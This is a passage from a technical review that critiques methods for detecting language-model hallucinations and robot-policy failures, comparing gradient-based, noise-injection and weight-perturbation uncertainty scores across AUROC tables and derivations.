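| Questions | EPGS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all | 0.813 | 0.723 |
| SQuAD, all | 0.774 | 0.678 |
| Natural Questions, all | 0.771 | 0.697 |
| SVAMP, all | 0.973 | 0.937 |
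| TriviaQA, consistent answers | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| SQuAD, consistent answers | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Natural Questions, consistent answers | 0.766 | 0.761 |

The lead on consistent answers is large only for SQuAD. On Natural Questions, a measure based on disagreement among sampled answers did almost as well, even though Liew and colleagues removed the questions with the most disagreement.

The results also depend on how one decides which answers are wrong. The figures above use BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. With labels based on shared words instead, EPGS led in only 6 of the 12 combinations and trailed on SQuAD for all three models. For Llama-3 on SQuAD, its score fell from 0.774 to 0.717, while that of the entropy over sampled meanings rose from 0.668 to 0.749. Liew and colleagues say the word-based labels penalize valid paraphrases. But random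 labeling errors would pull every method's score toward 0.5, and the competing methods improved. Some reference answers are also doubtful. In one of their examples, the reference answer for a certificate that people often earn after high school is "elementary school education certificate."

Further tests covered Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3-4B. EPGS performed best in six of nine combinations, including all three for the 14-billion-parameter model, where its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82. None of these models came out after early 2025. EPGS needs access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

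Liew and colleagues expect EPGS to flag rare but true facts, because models memorize these from few examples too. They count these flags as false positives. A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty might also flag such facts, since the training data contain little evidence for them.

### How much the noise contributes

The default noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each embedding value. Each embedding has thousands of values, so the full noise vector is about 8 times as long as the original embedding for Llama-2, 14 times for Llama-3 and 47 times for Mistral. Noise that large would probably make the question unreadable to the model. It is also far outside the small neighborhood in which Liew and colleagues claim the exchange holds, and it doesn't fit their definition of a stubborn error as one that survives small noise.

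We can see what large noise does to the score by writing $g'=g+d$. Liew and colleagues expect a large displacement $d$ to be nearly at right angles to $g$, in which case

$$S=\lVert g\rVert\left(1-\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2+\lVert d\rVert^2}}\right).$$

The score is about $\lVert d\rVert^2/(2\lVert g\rVert)$ when $d$ is short and about $\lVert g\rVert$ when $d$ is very long. For example, if $\lVert d\rVert=0.1$, doubling $\lVert g\rVert$ from 1 to 2 halves the score from 0.005 to 0.0025. If $\lVert d\rVert=100$, the same doubling raises the score from 0.99 to 1.96. So with enough noise, the score is close to the length of the original gradient, which can be computed without adding noise.

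Liew and colleagues instead take their results as a sign that sharpness is a large-scale property of the loss. They say the AUROC varied by less than two percentage points across four noise levels from 0.001 to 1, but this is true only for TriviaQA. For Llama-2 on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.785 at 0.001, 0.692 at the default of 0.1 and 0.798 at 1. They don't suggest why it should be lowest in the middle of the range. They also don't report how well the length of $g$ performs alone, which would show how much the noise adds.

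They did compare embedding noise with other disturbances, each time measuring how much the gradient turned. They regard dropout, here applied to 30% of the values, as a direct change to the parameters, so if their exchange argument is correct, it should work about as well as embedding noise. The AUROCs for Llama-3 were:

| Disturbance | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise | 0.813 | 0.774 | 0.771 |
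| Dropout | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| Adding "I just drank a coffee." | 0.809 | 0.760 | 0.755 |
| Paraphrasing the question | 0.762 | 0.683 | 0.730 |

Across both Llama models, embedding noise and dropout never differed by more than about 0.01, which Liew and colleagues call proof of the exchange. But a remark about coffee did nearly as well, although it is neither a small change to the embeddings nor a change to the parameters. A simpler explanation is that every version of the score contains the same factor $\lVert g\rVert$. Testing the exchange would require checking whether noise and dropout rank individual answers in the same order.

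The comparison has other problems. Adding "Please answer this:" to the prompt gives the same six AUROCs as embedding noise, to four decimal places, so one of the two rows may have been copied by mistake. Dropout is also a doubtful stand-in for the posterior. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo dropout assumes a model trained with dropout, but the language models they tested, including Llama-2, were trained without it.

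### Sharpness or confidence?

Liew and colleagues checked the link to curvature directly for 100 TriviaQA answers from Llama-3, half facts and half stubborn errors. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for each answer and found that it had a correlation of 0.855 with the EPGS score. The eigenvalue was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the facts. This is good evidence that the score tracks sharpness, at least for this model and dataset.

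As in Walter and colleagues' formula, however, sharpness shrinks as confidence approaches 100%. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and gives its answer the probability $p$, with log-odds $z$. If we ignore the curvature of $z$ itself, the length of the gradient and the largest eigenvalue are

$$\lVert g\rVert=(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta z\rVert,\qquad \lambda_{\max}\approx p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta z\rVert^2.$$

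Liew and colleagues required only that $p$ exceed 80%. If $p$ were typically 95% for the errors and 98% for the facts, the factor $p(1-p)$ alone would make the errors 2.4 times as sharp.

Confidence probably explains only part of the result. When Liew and colleagues took gradients from the model's output layer, where $1-p$ should matter most, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.585 for Llama-2 and 0.745 for Llama-3. With gradients from the last transformer block, it was 0.763 and 0.813. The gradient $\nabla_\theta z$ therefore seems to add information. If the posterior is roughly isotropic, the squared length of $\nabla_\theta z$ is proportional to the epistemic variance of the log-odds, so EPGS may reflect epistemic uncertainty through the parameter gradient rather than through the noise.

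### How far the last hidden state can move

In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu and colleagues stay with output stability, which EPGS abandons. They derive an exact formula for the Jacobian norm that determines their first-order radius around the last hidden state:

$$\lVert J\rVert_F^2=\sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2.$$

Here $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ is the row of output weights for that token, and $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of these rows. For two tokens, the norm is $\sqrt2\,p(1-p)\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert$. Raising $p$ from 50% to 99% therefore makes the radius about 25 times as large, whether or not the answer is right.

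Besides the school mathematics prompt that led Llama-3.1-8B to a wrong answer with a radius of 49,450, Liu and colleagues tried six other changes to the wording, instructions or examples. The model was wrong every time, and every wrong answer had a larger radius than the right answer's 8.2. Adding "7 days" to clarify the question raised the radius to 47.

The pattern also appears in averages. On MMLU, questions the model answered reliably (90% accuracy) had an average radius of 772. Questions classed as ambiguous (40% accuracy) had an average radius of 1,983, even though a small radius was one of the criteria for that class. On school mathematics problems, the averages were 2,407 and 3,413. The radius can also be large and steady when the model keeps repeating itself. Like the activation plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found, this stability shows that the model's output is hard to change,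 but it doesn't show that good evidence supports the output.

The radius was more useful for choosing prompts. When Liu and colleagues selected prompts for both accuracy and a large radius, the average accuracy was 72%, and it fell to 65% under the worst of their changes to the prompt. When they selected prompts that gave the right answer a high probability, the average was 70%, and it fell to 40%. The radius's failure to identify errors is evidence against treating output stability as a sign of knowledge, but it doesn't contradict their claims, because they present the radius as a complement to measures of uncertainty.

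### Squared gradient norms

The gradient of $p$ with respect to the parameters is a close counterpart to this Jacobian. When there are only two possible tokens, the gradient with respect to the output weights has length $\sqrt2\,p(1-p)\lVert h\rVert$, where $h$ is the last hidden state. Grünefeld and colleagues take the gradient with respect to all the parameters and use its squared length, $\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2$, as their epistemic score. This score relies on an isotropic posterior. For an answer with several tokens, they use the gradient of the average token probability. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty separately as the average of $p(1-p)$.

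The method needs one backward pass per answer, which took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds in the tests, while methods that sample more answers took 3 to 11 seconds. The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. They used TriviaQA and also TruthfulQA, whose questions cover common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The table shows the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct. P(True) is the probability the model gives when asked whether its own answer is true.

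| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (squared gradient norm) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Entropy over sampled meanings | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Averaged across models, the epistemic score was close to chance on TriviaQA and only slightly better on TruthfulQA, where adding it to the aleatoric score helped a little. Results differed widely between models. Phi-4's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA but 0.42 on TriviaQA, where right answers tended to have slightly larger gradients than wrong ones. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of three models and tested it on the fourth, the classifier did no better than chance on average.

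They conclude that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than researchers have assumed. A model may have learned a falsehood so thoroughly that all plausible parameter settings give the same wrong answer. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) takes the more common view that a confident answer with high epistemic uncertainty is likely to be a hallucination. The two claims are compatible, because high epistemic uncertainty can be a good reason to distrust an answer even if many false answers have low epistemic uncertainty.

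But the approximation may also explain the near-chance result. In the paper's checks on small classifiers with up to 67 million parameters, the score ranked inputs much like another estimate of epistemic variance, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. That estimate relied on the assumption that parameters are independent, and no such check exists for models the size of the language models, which have at least a billion parameters.

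EPGS also depends on a parameter gradient, but it did much better on TriviaQA. Part of the reason may be that the two methods take gradients of different functions, although their models, labels and choice of weights also differ. EPGS uses the gradient of the loss, which contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives its answer. The gradient of the probability contains $p(1-p)$ instead. If $p$ is 90%, these factors are 0.1 and 0.09. If $p$ is 10%, they are 0.9 and 0.09. The factor in the loss gradient is therefore much larger for the unlikely answer, while the factor in the probability gradient is the same for both. The gradient of the probability is the right one for estimating the probability's variance, but the loss gradient may be better at finding errors because its factor also increases as confidence falls.

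To capture epistemic uncertainty, *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds random values between 0 and 0.07 to activations in layers 20 to 32 and measures how much the sampled answers vary. In a case study, this noise raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. Like noise entering a dense first layer, it has the same effect on the next layer as a random change to that layer's biases. But the size of that change doesn't come from a posterior, and the answers also vary because of ordinary sampling, so the improvement may not come from capturing epistemic uncertainty.

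### Perturbed weights in robot policies

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images, the robot's position and an instruction into a short sequence of movements. Many such models don't output probabilities, so there is no entropy to compute. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) instead change the model's weights and measure how much the proposed movements differ.

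They add a random matrix to selected weight matrices:

$$\Delta W=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,AB^\top.$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the weight matrix, and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices of standard Gaussian numbers with $r=64$ columns each. Storing $A$ and $B$ takes far less memory than storing a separate random number for every weight. The entries of $\Delta W$ are uncorrelated, and each has variance $\sigma^2r/d_{\text{in}}$. To first order, the expected variance of a movement is therefore proportional to the squared length of its parameter gradient, as it is for Grünefeld and colleagues under an isotropic posterior. But Lee and Har actually change the weights, so they can also capture effects beyond the first order.

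The researchers compared the original model with four altered copies that all used the same random numbers to generate movements. Only the original controlled the robot, and each copy kept its weights for the whole task. They tested the method on π0.5 in 6,000 simulated attempts at household-style tasks with changed positions, surroundings or objects. They then tested the method on a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and had to pick up a black one.

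| Score | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement under weight changes | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Distance from familiar features | 0.625 | 0.822 |

The values are AUROCs for telling failed attempts from successful ones. The most direct comparison is with the variance of sampled movements, which uses the same formula but keeps the weights fixed and varies the random numbers. Changing the weights had a higher AUROC than this variance in all 12 simulated test sets, which supports the view that changing the weights reveals something that the model's randomness doesn't. However, the entropy of sampled positions, which also keeps the weights fixed, had the highest AUROC in five of the 12 sets, as many as changing the weights did.

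On the real robot, random network distillation worked best. This method trains a small network to imitate a fixed random one on familiar features and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure may coincide more closely when there is only one task. With only 20 failures and 30 successes in the test, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the lead over sampled movements could be due to chance.

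The method's performance depends heavily on $\sigma$, the size of the weight changes. Lee and Har chose $\sigma=0.6$ for the simulations and 0.1 for the real robot. On the real-robot attempts they used for tuning, the AUROC was 0.750 at $\sigma=0.1$ but 0.400 at 0.3. They call the method training-free, but choosing $\sigma$ required examples of both success and failure. If the altered copies were samples from a posterior, the training data would determine how widely their weights vary.

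Robots can fail for reasons that more training data wouldn't remove, so these tests don't isolate epistemic uncertainty. Lee and Har also didn't add noise to the camera images or the instruction, so it's unknown whether input changes would have predicted the same failures.
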